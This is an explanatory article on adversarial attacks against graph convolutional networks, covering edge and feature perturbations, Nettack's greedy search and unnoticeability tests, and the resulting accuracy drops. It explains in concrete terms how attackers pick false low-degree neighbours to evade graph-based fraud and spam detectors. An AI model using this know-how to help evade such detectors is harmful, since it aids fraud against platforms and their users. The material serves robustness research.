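# Adversarial attacks on node classification in graph convolutional networks, and certified robustness for individual nodes

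## What does a graph convolutional network compute, and what can an attacker change?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Each layer replaces a node's vector of numbers with a weighted combination of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Kipf and Welling introduced GCNs in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). GCNs are now among the most popular graph neural networks (GNNs), a family of models that pass information along edges. They are usually used for node classification, which means predicting a class for every node in a graph when the classes of only some are known.

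An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier err. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. Its algorithm, Nettack, sharply reduced accuracy with only a few changes. Later work studied robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter the class predicted for a given node.

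People have a reason to fool such classifiers when they are used to filter spam and fraud. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a GCN that screens comments at Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The graph network in *PromoGuardian* (2025) flagged 37,517 accounts a day for abusing a platform's promotions. Such classifiers are also used to detect fake accounts on social networks, and the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes attacks that hide these accounts by altering numbers such as follower counts or by planting one crafted account beside them.

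### One graph, few labels

A citation network is a standard example. The nodes are scientific papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and a paper's class is its topic. Cora, for instance, contains 2,708 machine learning papers. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019) lists its seven topics, which include genetic algorithms and theory.

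Two matrices represent the graph and its node features. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and a 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so their A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word in a fixed dictionary (1,433 words for Cora), with a 1 where the paper uses the word.

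Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, which on Cora comes to 140 papers, about 5% of the graph. They also used the feature vectors of every paper during training, including the test papers. This is the transductive setting, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019) define in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* as one where all the test nodes, with their features and edges, are present during training and only their class labels are missing. The setting fits the task, which is to predict the missing labels in a single graph. It also suits the network, which mixes a labelled paper's vector with those of its unlabelled neighbours, because removing the test papers would remove many of those neighbours. In the inductive setting, the nodes to classify join the graph only after training.

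The difference between the transductive and inductive settings matters a good deal for robustness claims. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the transductive setting a defender can store the clean graph and restore it if someone alters the graph after training. This makes the defender perfectly robust without learning anything that would help with a new node. The paper also traces most of the gains that earlier work credited to adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed graphs) to the use of the model's own predictions for the clean test nodes as extra training labels. *EvA* (2025) repeats the warning and reports its main attack results in the inductive setting.

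### Two rounds of averaging

The standard GCN has two layers:

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₁ ) W₂ ), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

The matrix Â is A with self-loops added and its entries rescaled. Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that a paper's own words count in its average. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of edges, including the self-loop. Multiplying by D^(−1/2) on both sides turns the entry for two linked nodes u and v into 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are their entries in D. Without this scaling, a paper with a hundred links would end up with far larger numbers than a paper with two.

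The product ÂX therefore gives each paper a weighted sum of its own word vector and its neighbours' word vectors. The weight matrix W₁ compresses that sum into a short list of hidden numbers, often 16 or 32, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second layer applies the same weighted sum to the hidden numbers, and W₂ turns the result into one score per class, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, so row v of Z holds the class probabilities of node v. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂, which all nodes share, by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy, the sum of −ln(probability of the correct class) over the labelled nodes.

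The averaging can improve accuracy considerably. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignored the graph reached 55.9% accuracy and a two-layer GCN reached 79.8%. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) retuned GCN and two other older designs on 18 datasets and found them highly competitive with the newer graph transformers. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (October 2026), still treated two layers as the usual choice because deeper GCNs tend to over-smooth, meaning the vectors of different nodes become too alike to tell apart. Edges do not always help. On Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) withheld all test-period nodes from training, and a plain random forest on the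 raw features beat every graph model in the comparison.

Two layers also fix how far information travels. Take four papers in a chain, a – b – c – d, and ask what decides the class of a. In the first layer b takes in features from c, and in the second a takes in the result from b. Paper d is three steps away, so its words never arrive. Leaving out the ReLU for a moment, the two layers amount to multiplying X by Â², and the row of Â² that belongs to a holds the weight of each paper's features in a's scores:

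| Graph | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Weight of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain a – b – c – d | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Edge c – d deleted | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Edge a – d inserted | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The zero for d in the chain remains when we restore the ReLU. In general, a network with k layers computes a node's output from its k-hop neighbourhood (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*). Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, use this to shrink the matrices to the neighbourhood of the one node they study, so their proofs take much less computation.

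In the second row of the table, deleting the edge between c and d changes a's scores even though d's features carry no weight in those scores. The deletion leaves c with fewer neighbours, so the normalisation gives c a larger share. The two-hop rule is exact for feature changes, but for edge changes the edges that lead out of the two-hop neighbourhood also matter.

An attack succeeds when it pushes a node's classification margin below zero. The margin is the logit of a reference class minus the highest logit of any other class. The reference is the true class when measuring accuracy, and the predicted class when checking whether the prediction can change. For example, if a paper's logits are 2.0 for "neural networks", 1.2 for "theory" and lower for every other class, its margin for "neural networks" is 0.8. Log-probabilities give the same margin as logits, because log-softmax subtracts the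 same amount from every logit.

### What the attacker may choose

Attacks differ in which part of the data they change. A structure perturbation adds or removes edges, and a feature perturbation alters entries of X; Nettack can do both. Node injection adds new nodes with edges the attacker chooses and leaves the existing nodes as they are. This is often more plausible, since opening an account on a social network is easier than editing a stranger's friendships. Some attackers also set training labels. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), the attacker attaches a small pattern to a few training nodes and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained network later assigns that class to any node with the pattern.

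An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the model's weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from altered data. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion makes little sense in the transductive setting, where test nodes are part of the training data and the operator has to retrain on the changed graph. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) takes the opposite view for fraud detectors, where a deployed model scores incoming activity. Both views can be right, depending on when the operator retrains. If a platform retrains every night and scores accounts all day, an attacker can evade the current model during the day, and any changes still in the graph that night will poison the next one. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) studies attackers who combine the two.

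Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the common three-way split. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, while a black-box attacker has neither and often must rely on the model's answers to queries. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, so it trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and attacks that, hoping the attack will also work on the real model. These terms are used loosely. The backdoor work above also calls its attacker gray-box, though that attacker has only a small part of the training data, so it is safer to check what the attacker has than to rely on the term. An adaptive attack also uses full knowledge of the defence it faces. Zügner and colleagues give the attacker the whole graph by default, reasoning that a vulnerability analysis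 should cover the worst case.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the predicted class of one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over all nodes. Targeted attacks can be direct or influencer attacks. A direct attack edits the target itself, for example by adding citations to the paper being classified. An influencer attack edits only other nodes and relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who uses hijacked accounts to change the prediction for an account outside the fraudster's control. This can't happen with a fixed classifier that treats each input separately, because editing one input doesn't affect the predictions for others.

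### Budgets, and the attack as an optimisation problem

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole graph. The simplest limit is a global budget Δ on the total number of changes. With A′ and X′ for the altered matrices, and each pair of nodes counted once, it reads:

(number of entries where X′ differs from X) + (number of node pairs where A′ differs from A) ≤ Δ

A local budget limits the changes at each node. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, combine a global budget B for edges with a local budget b_v for each node v, and let the user specify edges that the attacker cannot change. For features, Zügner and Günnemann's certification paper allows Q changes in total and q per node, with q set to 1% of the number of features, or about 29 words on the citation graph Cora-ML.

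A global budget alone can allow an attacker far too many changes. Gosch and colleagues note that on Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. The 798 counts each edge twice, once per direction. Counting each edge once gives 399 changes, which is still about seventy times the average degree and enough to rewrite many neighbourhoods completely. Accuracy under a 5% budget is therefore a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who can make only a few changes at any one node.

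With a budget in place, a targeted attack on node v with reference class y becomes a constrained maximisation:

maximise, over all allowed (A′, X′), the largest value of ln Z′(v, c) − ln Z′(v, y) among classes c ≠ y

Here Z′ is the network's output on the altered graph. The quantity is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive maximum means that some allowed change alters the node's classification. A certificate has to show that the maximum is below zero.

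The weights that produce Z′ depend on the type of attack. In an evasion attack, they are trained on the clean graph and stay fixed during the search. In a poisoning attack, they minimise the training loss on (A′, X′), so each candidate graph requires training a new network. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, with an outer search over graphs and an inner training run for each. A global attack replaces the single node's margin with the loss over all unlabelled nodes. The attacker usually lacks these nodes' true labels and has to estimate them.

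Even with fixed weights, searching every possible set of edge changes is infeasible. The largest connected component of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes. An attacker could link or unlink any of its roughly 3.9 million node pairs, and there are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of them. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly either, because it takes small continuous steps and an edge is either present or absent. Practical attacks therefore rely on approximations, so a failed attack does not prove that the node was safe.

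### The graphs in the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from four citation networks. The sizes of the three smaller ones are from Zügner and Günnemann's certification paper, and the size of ogbn-arxiv is from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) and Ngo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Largest connected component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | 2,879 | 7 | 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges |
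| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 3,703 | 6 | 2,110 nodes, 3,757 edges |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | whole graph |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | whole graph |

Cora-ML and Cora are different graphs, though both have seven classes. Many attack papers keep only a graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which a path joins every pair. For Citeseer, this removes a third of the nodes. Published edge counts also vary by a factor of two, depending on whether each edge is counted once or in both directions. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) counts both directions and gives Cora-ML 15,962 edges.

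PubMed contains papers on diabetes in three classes. The 40 classes of ogbn-arxiv are subject areas of computer science. According to *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (2026), each ogbn-arxiv paper's features are 128 numbers, the average of the word embeddings (learned numerical vectors) of its title and abstract. A budget that counts changed words therefore has no direct meaning for this graph. For the smaller graphs Cora-ML and PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann use 0/1 word indicators, whereas Mafi and colleagues treat the features as continuous and measure the total size of the change, so feature budgets from the two papers are not comparable.

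## Why can a few changed edges flip a node's class?

A GCN layer computes a node's new vector partly from its neighbours' vectors, so an attacker who can add edges can choose some of those inputs. A few false edges can be enough to change the node's class because most nodes have few genuine neighbours. On PubMed, the average node has 4.5 neighbours.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the trained network assigns each node a score based on its features, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sign of the score after one averaging step decides the node's class. The target node scores +1, as do its two neighbours. The attacker links the target to nodes that score −1.

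With a plain mean, the target's own score also counts, so the attacker must outweigh three scores of +1. Three false neighbours, each scoring −1, produce a tie, and a fourth makes the mean negative: (3 − 4)/7 = −0.14.

The GCN's weights, 1/√(d_u d_v), make this easier. Let the true neighbours have a normalised degree (links plus self-loop) of 10 and the false ones 3. A value of 3 describes a paper with a single link of its own, plus the self-loop and the attacker's new edge. Two false neighbours bring the target's normalised degree to 5, and the result is

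1/5 + 2/√(5·10) − 2/√(5·3) = 0.20 + 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.03

so two edges are enough. Other combinations of degrees give these results:

| Averaging rule | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false | 4 false | 5 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| GCN, true neighbours 10, false 3 | 0.28 | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| GCN, all neighbours 10 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
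| GCN, true neighbours 3, false 10 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

In general, take n true neighbours of normalised degree a and k false ones of normalised degree b. The sign flips once

k/√b > n/√a + 1/√d, where d = n + k + 1

Each false vote weighs more when b is small, so the attacker does best by adding false neighbours that have very few links. The attack also needs fewer edges when n is small, because there are fewer true votes to outweigh. With the same degrees of 10 and 3, a target with twenty true neighbours needs twelve false edges instead of two.

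Deleting edges achieves much less here. If the attacker removes both true neighbours, the target still has its own score of +1 and keeps its class. Deletions only remove supporting scores and are limited to the node's existing neighbours, while an attacker inserting edges can choose from thousands of nodes to add opposing scores.

The averaging is fragile partly because the node's own features get no extra weight. If the layer reserved half the weight for the target's own score and split the rest evenly among the neighbours, k false neighbours would leave a result of 2/(2 + k), which is always positive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* They show that in a simplified linear network on homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class, extra weight on a node's own vector reduces the damage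 from a harmful edge. The drawback is that the network then relies more on the node's own features, which may predict its class poorly without the graph.

### What attacks add in practice

Real attacks follow much the same pattern as the toy example. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined Nettack and three gradient-based attacks. In all four, changing edges worked better than changing features, and changing features alone generally failed to flip the target's class. The attacks also tended to add edges rather than remove them. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of edge changes to the averaging. Changing one edge alters every component of the averaged vector, while changing one word alters a single component, and the other neighbours can mask that change.

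They measured the similarity of two papers with the Jaccard score, the number of words both papers use divided by the number that at least one uses. They call their main graph Cora-ML, but its size matches Cora. For nodes that a GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, they compared each node's similarity to its neighbours before and after an attack. The attack sharply increased the number of neighbours that had little in common with the target. For example, paper 200 had three links, and Nettack deleted the one to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with paper 200. Nettack could also have changed words but changed none.

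To check that these edges caused the errors, Wu and colleagues selected 40 target nodes per graph: the ten with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. After Nettack and retraining, the GCN classified 2.5% of the targets on their main graph correctly. When they deleted every edge between papers with no common words before retraining, it classified 60% correctly, and accuracy on the clean graph barely changed (80.9% against 80.7%). This is good evidence that the edges caused the errors, but weak evidence that deleting them is a lasting defence, since an attacker who knows the rule can pick papers that share a word or two. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) tested seven popular defences against adaptive attacks and found little or no gain from most of them.

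Zhu and colleagues allowed Nettack one edge change per target on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer, and looked at the 424 changes that were effective against correctly classified nodes. All but one were insertions. All 424 reduced homophily, which means that each either linked the target to a node of another class or cut a link to a node of its own class. They also proved that, for the simplified network on a homophilic graph, a single edge change raises the attacker's objective only if it lowers homophily. The converse does not hold, and many edges between classes do no harm.

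### Outliers and the breakdown point

In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an average is the smallest fraction of inputs that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean of n values, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The median achieves the best possible value, about one half. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, apply this to GNNs by treating each false edge as an extra data point in a neighbourhood's average. In their example of a Nettack attack on one node, the false neighbours formed a tight cluster. Outliers making up about 25% of the points were enough to push the average outside the convex hull of the clean points, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

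The breakdown point overstates the attacker's strength because it allows inputs of any size. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs from false edges are bounded. An attacker who edits only edges can only use existing nodes' vectors. In the worked example, where every score is +1 or −1, the plain mean is no less robust than a majority vote, since it flips only when the false neighbours outnumber the target and its true neighbours together.

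The mean is easier to flip than a majority vote when the votes differ in strength. Suppose the target and its two neighbours each score only +0.3, perhaps because their papers use few words typical of the topic. Adding one false neighbour at −1 pulls the mean to −0.025, while the median stays at +0.3. The attacker therefore benefits from choosing wrong-class nodes with extreme scores. Geisler and colleagues' remedy, the Soft Medoid, gives more weight to inputs that lie close to the others.

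### A trace in the adjacency matrix

False edges can also raise the rank of the adjacency matrix. A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength, and the rank is the number of patterns needed. If a graph has two groups of ten papers, and every paper links to itself and to every other paper in its group, the matrix has only two distinct rows, so its rank is 2, and both singular values are 10. Adding one link between the groups raises the rank to 4, but neither of the two new singular values can exceed 1. Real graphs are far messier, though *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes many of them as low-rank and sparse.

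In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues compared singular values before and after Nettack attacks. The large values hardly moved, while the small ones changed. They attribute this to an attack on one node changing very little of the graph. The false edges all meet at the target and form a star, and the largest singular value of a star with m edges is √m. Nettack's budget was the target's degree plus two, so a target with two neighbours gets at most four false edges, and this value is at most 2. Keeping only the components with the ten largest singular values in the adjacency and feature matrices removes most of the attack. A GCN retrained on them correctly classified 59% of the attacked targets on Cora-ML, up from 1%.

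Later work, such as *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023), describes this as attacks increasing the rank of the adjacency matrix. An attack on one target increases the rank very little, because edges that share an endpoint change only one row and one column and so can raise it by at most 2, however many there are. It is more useful to know that the change falls among the weak patterns.

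High rank also does not seem to cause the misclassification. Entezari and colleagues built an attack, LowBlow, that moves the changes into the strong patterns, and a GCN still classified only 6% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML. However, LowBlow was easy to notice because it altered the graph's degree distribution. When they kept only the edge changes that preserved the distribution, the attack became high-rank again, so the high rank looks like a side effect of staying inconspicuous.

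### Measuring the noise of a single edge

If the voting account is right, it should predict which edges do the most damage. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with a formula for the "noise" that a new link between target u and node v brings in:

noise(u, v) = dissimilarity(u, v) / √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1))

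The denominator gives the GCN's weight for the new edge, which increases both normalised degrees by one. The dissimilarity is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for the two nodes. It is large when the surrogate assigns a high probability to some class for v and a low probability to the same class for u.

The attacks targeted 1,000 random test nodes in each of three graphs after training. Each attack could add at most as many links as the target had neighbours. The table shows the share of attacks on a GCN that succeeded.

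| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the links with the most noise | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% |
| Nettack | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% |
| Shortlist by noise, then choose by margin | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% |

The formula alone performs well considering that it needs only one pass over the clean graph. It is weaker than Nettack because it ignores how each new link changes the effect of the next one. It works very well as a filter. The third attack considered only five candidates for each link in the budget and still beat Nettack on all three graphs.

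The nodes it chose fit the worked example closely. Their average degree was 1.66 on Cora, 1.60 on Citeseer and 1.15 on PubMed, against graph averages of 4.08, 3.48 and 4.50. None of them shared the target's class on Cora and PubMed, and 1% did on Citeseer. They were also extreme, as expected from the argument about outliers. The surrogate's average confidence in their class was above 99% on Cora and PubMed, though only 75% on Citeseer. On Cora, only 31% of the chosen nodes came from the target's second most likely class, although an attacker might be expected to favor that class.

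Part of the weakness seems to come from the GCN's degree-based weights. The links with the most noise succeeded on 46.3% of Cora targets when the victim was a graph attention network, which learns its neighbour weights. That rate is lower than against a GCN, but some of the drop could come from choosing the links with a GCN surrogate.

*GUARD* (2022) reports that attacks on Cora and PubMed repeatedly connected different targets to the same false neighbours, most of which had degree 2 or less. The formula also accounts for this pattern, because a false neighbour's low degree helps the attacker whatever the target is. In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern, in which gradient-based attacks favour nodes at the tips of chain-like subgraphs. They argue instead that these nodes are useful because they are far from the target and so more likely to have another label.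 Nodes at the tips of chains also have few links, so this finding cannot separate the effect of distance from that of degree.

### When linked nodes usually differ

Fang and colleagues limit their claims to homophilic graphs. In a heterophilic graph, most edges already join nodes of different classes, so it is less obvious why adding another such edge should hurt. Zhu and colleagues measure homophily with the homophily ratio, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. It is 0.80 for Cora and PubMed and 0.74 for Citeseer. With random edges and equally large classes, it would be one divided by the number of classes.

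In their simplified network, which links help an attacker on a heterophilic graph depends on degree. If the target or the false neighbour has few links, the attacker still gains only by linking the target to another class. If both have many links and homophily is low enough, the attacker gains instead by linking the target to nodes of its own class. This happens because a two-layer network passes on a neighbour's averaged vector. A node with one link still carries mostly its own features, while a node with fifty links carries mostly its neighbours' features, which in such a graph come mostly from other classes. The reversal needs quite extreme conditions. With five classes, a target with ten neighbours and a false neighbour with twenty, it occurs only if fewer than about 8% of a node's neighbours share its class, compared with 20% under random wiring.

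Nettack's changes never reached that regime. Zhu and colleagues ran the same one-edge test on FB100, a Facebook friendship network with two classes and a ratio of 0.53, and on Snap Patents, a patent citation network with five classes and a ratio of 0.13. All 163 effective changes were insertions. Almost all the false neighbours had degree 1 or 2, and none had degree above 5. Only 50% of the new edges on FB100 and 65% on Snap Patents joined nodes with different true labels, but all of them joined nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes on the clean graph.

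The attacker needs a node that the network assigns to another class, and the node's true class matters only when the network predicts it correctly. On FB100 the GCN classified only 56% of the targets correctly without an attack, so true labels are a poor guide to an edge's effect. Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, likewise relate the weakness on heterophilic graphs to dissimilarity between features averaged over neighbours. Comparing the two endpoints' own words, as Wu and colleagues did on citation graphs, would be a much weaker test for adversarial edges on heterophilic graphs, because many genuine edges would also fail it.

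## How does an attacker choose the changes that flip one chosen node?

Even among false neighbours that have few links and resemble another class, an attacker has thousands of candidates, and each added edge changes the effect of the next. Most targeted attacks therefore work greedily. They make the one change that most damages the target's classification, then search the altered graph again, until they reach the allowed number of changes. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the damage from a change and how many changes they consider. Nettack introduced this approach in 2018, and later attacks are easiest to understand as modifications of it.

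### A linear stand-in for the network

In a direct poisoning attack on Cora-ML, retraining the GCN for every candidate change would take about 2,800 training runs per added edge. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by training a single surrogate model on the clean graph and keeping its weights fixed during the search. The GCN under attack trains on the altered graph only after the search ends.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix W:

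Z′ = softmax(Â²XW)

The margin is the same with or without the softmax, so for a target v with reference class y the attack maximises the surrogate loss

L = (largest value of [Â²XW](v, c) among classes c ≠ y) − [Â²XW](v, y)

which is the surrogate's margin with the sign reversed.

Edge changes don't affect XW, so Nettack computes it once, as a table with a row of class scores for each node based only on that node's own words. Flipping an edge (adding it if absent, deleting it if present) changes only the weights on these rows, and those weights are the entries in the target's row of Â².

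Take the chain of four papers a – b – c – d again, with a as the target. Its class is "neural networks" and the only rival is "theory". Suppose that each paper's "theory" score minus its "neural networks" score is −1 for a and b, +1 for c and +3 for d. Six flips are possible:

| Change | Surrogate loss for a |
|---|---|
| None | −0.62 |
| Insert a – d | +0.33 |
| Insert a – c | −0.04 |
| Insert b – d | −0.23 |
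| Delete c – d | −0.59 |
| Delete a – b | −1.00 |
| Delete b – c | −1.00 |

With a budget of one change, Nettack inserts a – d and the prediction flips. If an influencer attacker controls only b, the best option is to insert b – d, which narrows the margin but leaves a correctly classified. The two deletions near a help the defender because they cut a off from papers that score for "theory".

### Scoring thousands of flips cheaply

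Recomputing Â² for every candidate would be slow, but very little of it changes. For two different nodes u and v,

[Â²](u, v) = (a_uv/d_u + a_uv/d_v + Σ_k a_uk a_kv/d_k) / √(d_u d_v)

where a_uv is 1 if the nodes are linked and 0 otherwise, and the degrees d include the self-loop. The sum runs over the neighbours that u and v share. Flipping the edge m – n changes only the degrees of m and n, so among the shared neighbours only the terms for m and n can change. Nettack subtracts their old terms and adds the new ones, which takes the same handful of operations however large the graph is.

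For example, adding the edge a – d to the chain increases the weight of c in a's scores. Before the change, a and c share only one neighbour, b, which has degree 3, so the weight is (1/3)/√(2·3) = 0.136. The new edge makes d a second shared neighbour, also with degree 3, and raises a's degree from 2 to 3, so the weight becomes (1/3 + 1/3)/√(3·3) = 0.222.

Feature changes are simpler still. Once the rival class c is fixed, the loss is linear in X, and switching on word i at node u changes it by

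[Â²](v, u) × (W(i, c) − W(i, y))

Switching on a word at node u changes the loss by the weight of u's features in the target's scores, multiplied by how much more the word counts towards the rival class than towards the current one. Switching a word off reverses the sign. At each step, Nettack compares the best edge flip with the best word flip and makes the one that gives the higher loss.

The total running time is of the order

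Δ · |𝒜| · (N · h + D)

where Δ is the budget, |𝒜| the number of nodes the attacker may edit, N the number of nodes in the graph, h the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D the number of features. In the authors' measurements, the time grew linearly with the number of edge changes and with the number of attacker nodes. The factor N is what later becomes a problem, since every attacker node could link to any node in the graph.

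Mafi and colleagues derive the same two-factor product for targeted feature attacks and choose all the word flips from one ranking. This takes about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with roughly 350 for Nettack. With five words changed on the target itself, their attack flips 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer, while Nettack flips 19.5% and 10.5%. Even the better attack fails on more than three quarters of the targets, so changing a few words has limited effect.

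### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues argue that limiting the number of changes is not enough, because even a modest number can make a graph look wrong. Nettack therefore discards any candidate change that fails either of two tests.

The test for edges compares degree distributions. In many real networks, the share of nodes with x links falls roughly as x^(−α), a power law. The attack ignores nodes below a minimum degree and estimates α for the clean graph, the altered graph and the two sets of degrees pooled together. It then computes a likelihood-ratio statistic Λ, which measures how much better two separate power laws fit the data than one shared law. A Λ near zero means the two graphs' degrees could easily have come from the same law.

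Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, whereas a statistician would usually reject the shared law only when Λ exceeds 3.84, the 5% level of the test. The lower threshold corresponds to a significance level of 95%, so the test would flag 19 out of 20 pairs of graphs that really did share one law. The threshold is this strict because someone looking for tampering would rather follow up many false alarms than miss an attack. One edge flip changes only two degrees, so this check also takes constant time per candidate.

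For words, the test uses a graph in which two words are linked if they have ever appeared in the same paper. Imagine a walker who starts at a random word of paper u and takes one random step in this graph. Nettack may add word i only if the walker reaches it with sufficient probability:

p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) · Σ_j E_ij/d_j > σ

S_u is the set of words originally in the paper, and j runs over them. E_ij is 1 if words i and j have appeared together, and d_j is the number of words that j has appeared with. The threshold σ is half the highest value any word could reach. The attacker can always remove words, since this creates no new combination.

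Suppose a paper has three words, which co-occur with 10, 20 and 100 other words. The highest possible probability is (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/100)/3 = 0.053, so the threshold is half of that, 0.027. A new word that has appeared with only the first word scores 0.033 and passes, while one that has appeared with only the other two scores 0.020 and fails. Appearing with one specialised word can therefore count for more than appearing with several common ones.

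The word test changes which words the attack picks. Without the tests, the words it changed most often in neural network papers included "david" and "averages". With the tests, they included "bayesian", "inference" and "probabilistic", which already occur in that class. The constrained attack still succeeded on the surrogate model. Without the degree test, the altered graph's degree distribution drifted steadily away from the original.

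Both tests have obvious gaps. The degree test applies to the whole graph, so a paper with two links can gain four more without the graph failing the test, although anyone checking that paper would see its links triple. Neither test compares the two papers that a new edge joins, which is why Wu and colleagues' word-overlap filter could catch so many false edges.

### What Nettack did to retrained networks

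The main experiment used the largest connected components of Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes. For each of five random splits, Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes, using half of them for training and half for validation. They chose 40 test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, with the same mix of high-scoring, low-scoring and random nodes as in Wu and colleagues' test. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection under-represents high-degree nodes and so makes attacks look more effective than they are.

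The attack budget for each target was its degree plus two. Influencer attacks could use five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. After every attack, a new model was trained on the altered graph. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained model still classified correctly. CLN (Column Network) is another graph network, and DeepWalk learns node vectors from random walks without using features.

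| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, influencer | Gradient baseline | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| | CLN | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| | CLN | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
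| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | CLN | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Direct attacks greatly reduce the GCN's accuracy on the target nodes and also work against models unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk does almost as badly as the GCN, although it shares neither features nor a training procedure with the surrogate. CLN is the most robust, particularly on PolBlogs.

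Influencer attacks are much weaker. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, a random baseline that adds edges between the target and nodes of other classes, without using a model, does slightly more damage to the GCN than Nettack does through the target's neighbours. On PolBlogs, where the average blog has 27 links, influencer attacks hardly affect the GCN. DeepWalk's accuracy there rises from 0.63 to 0.91 after the influencer attack, which is hard to explain as an effect of the attack and suggests that the accuracy measured before the attack is unreliable.

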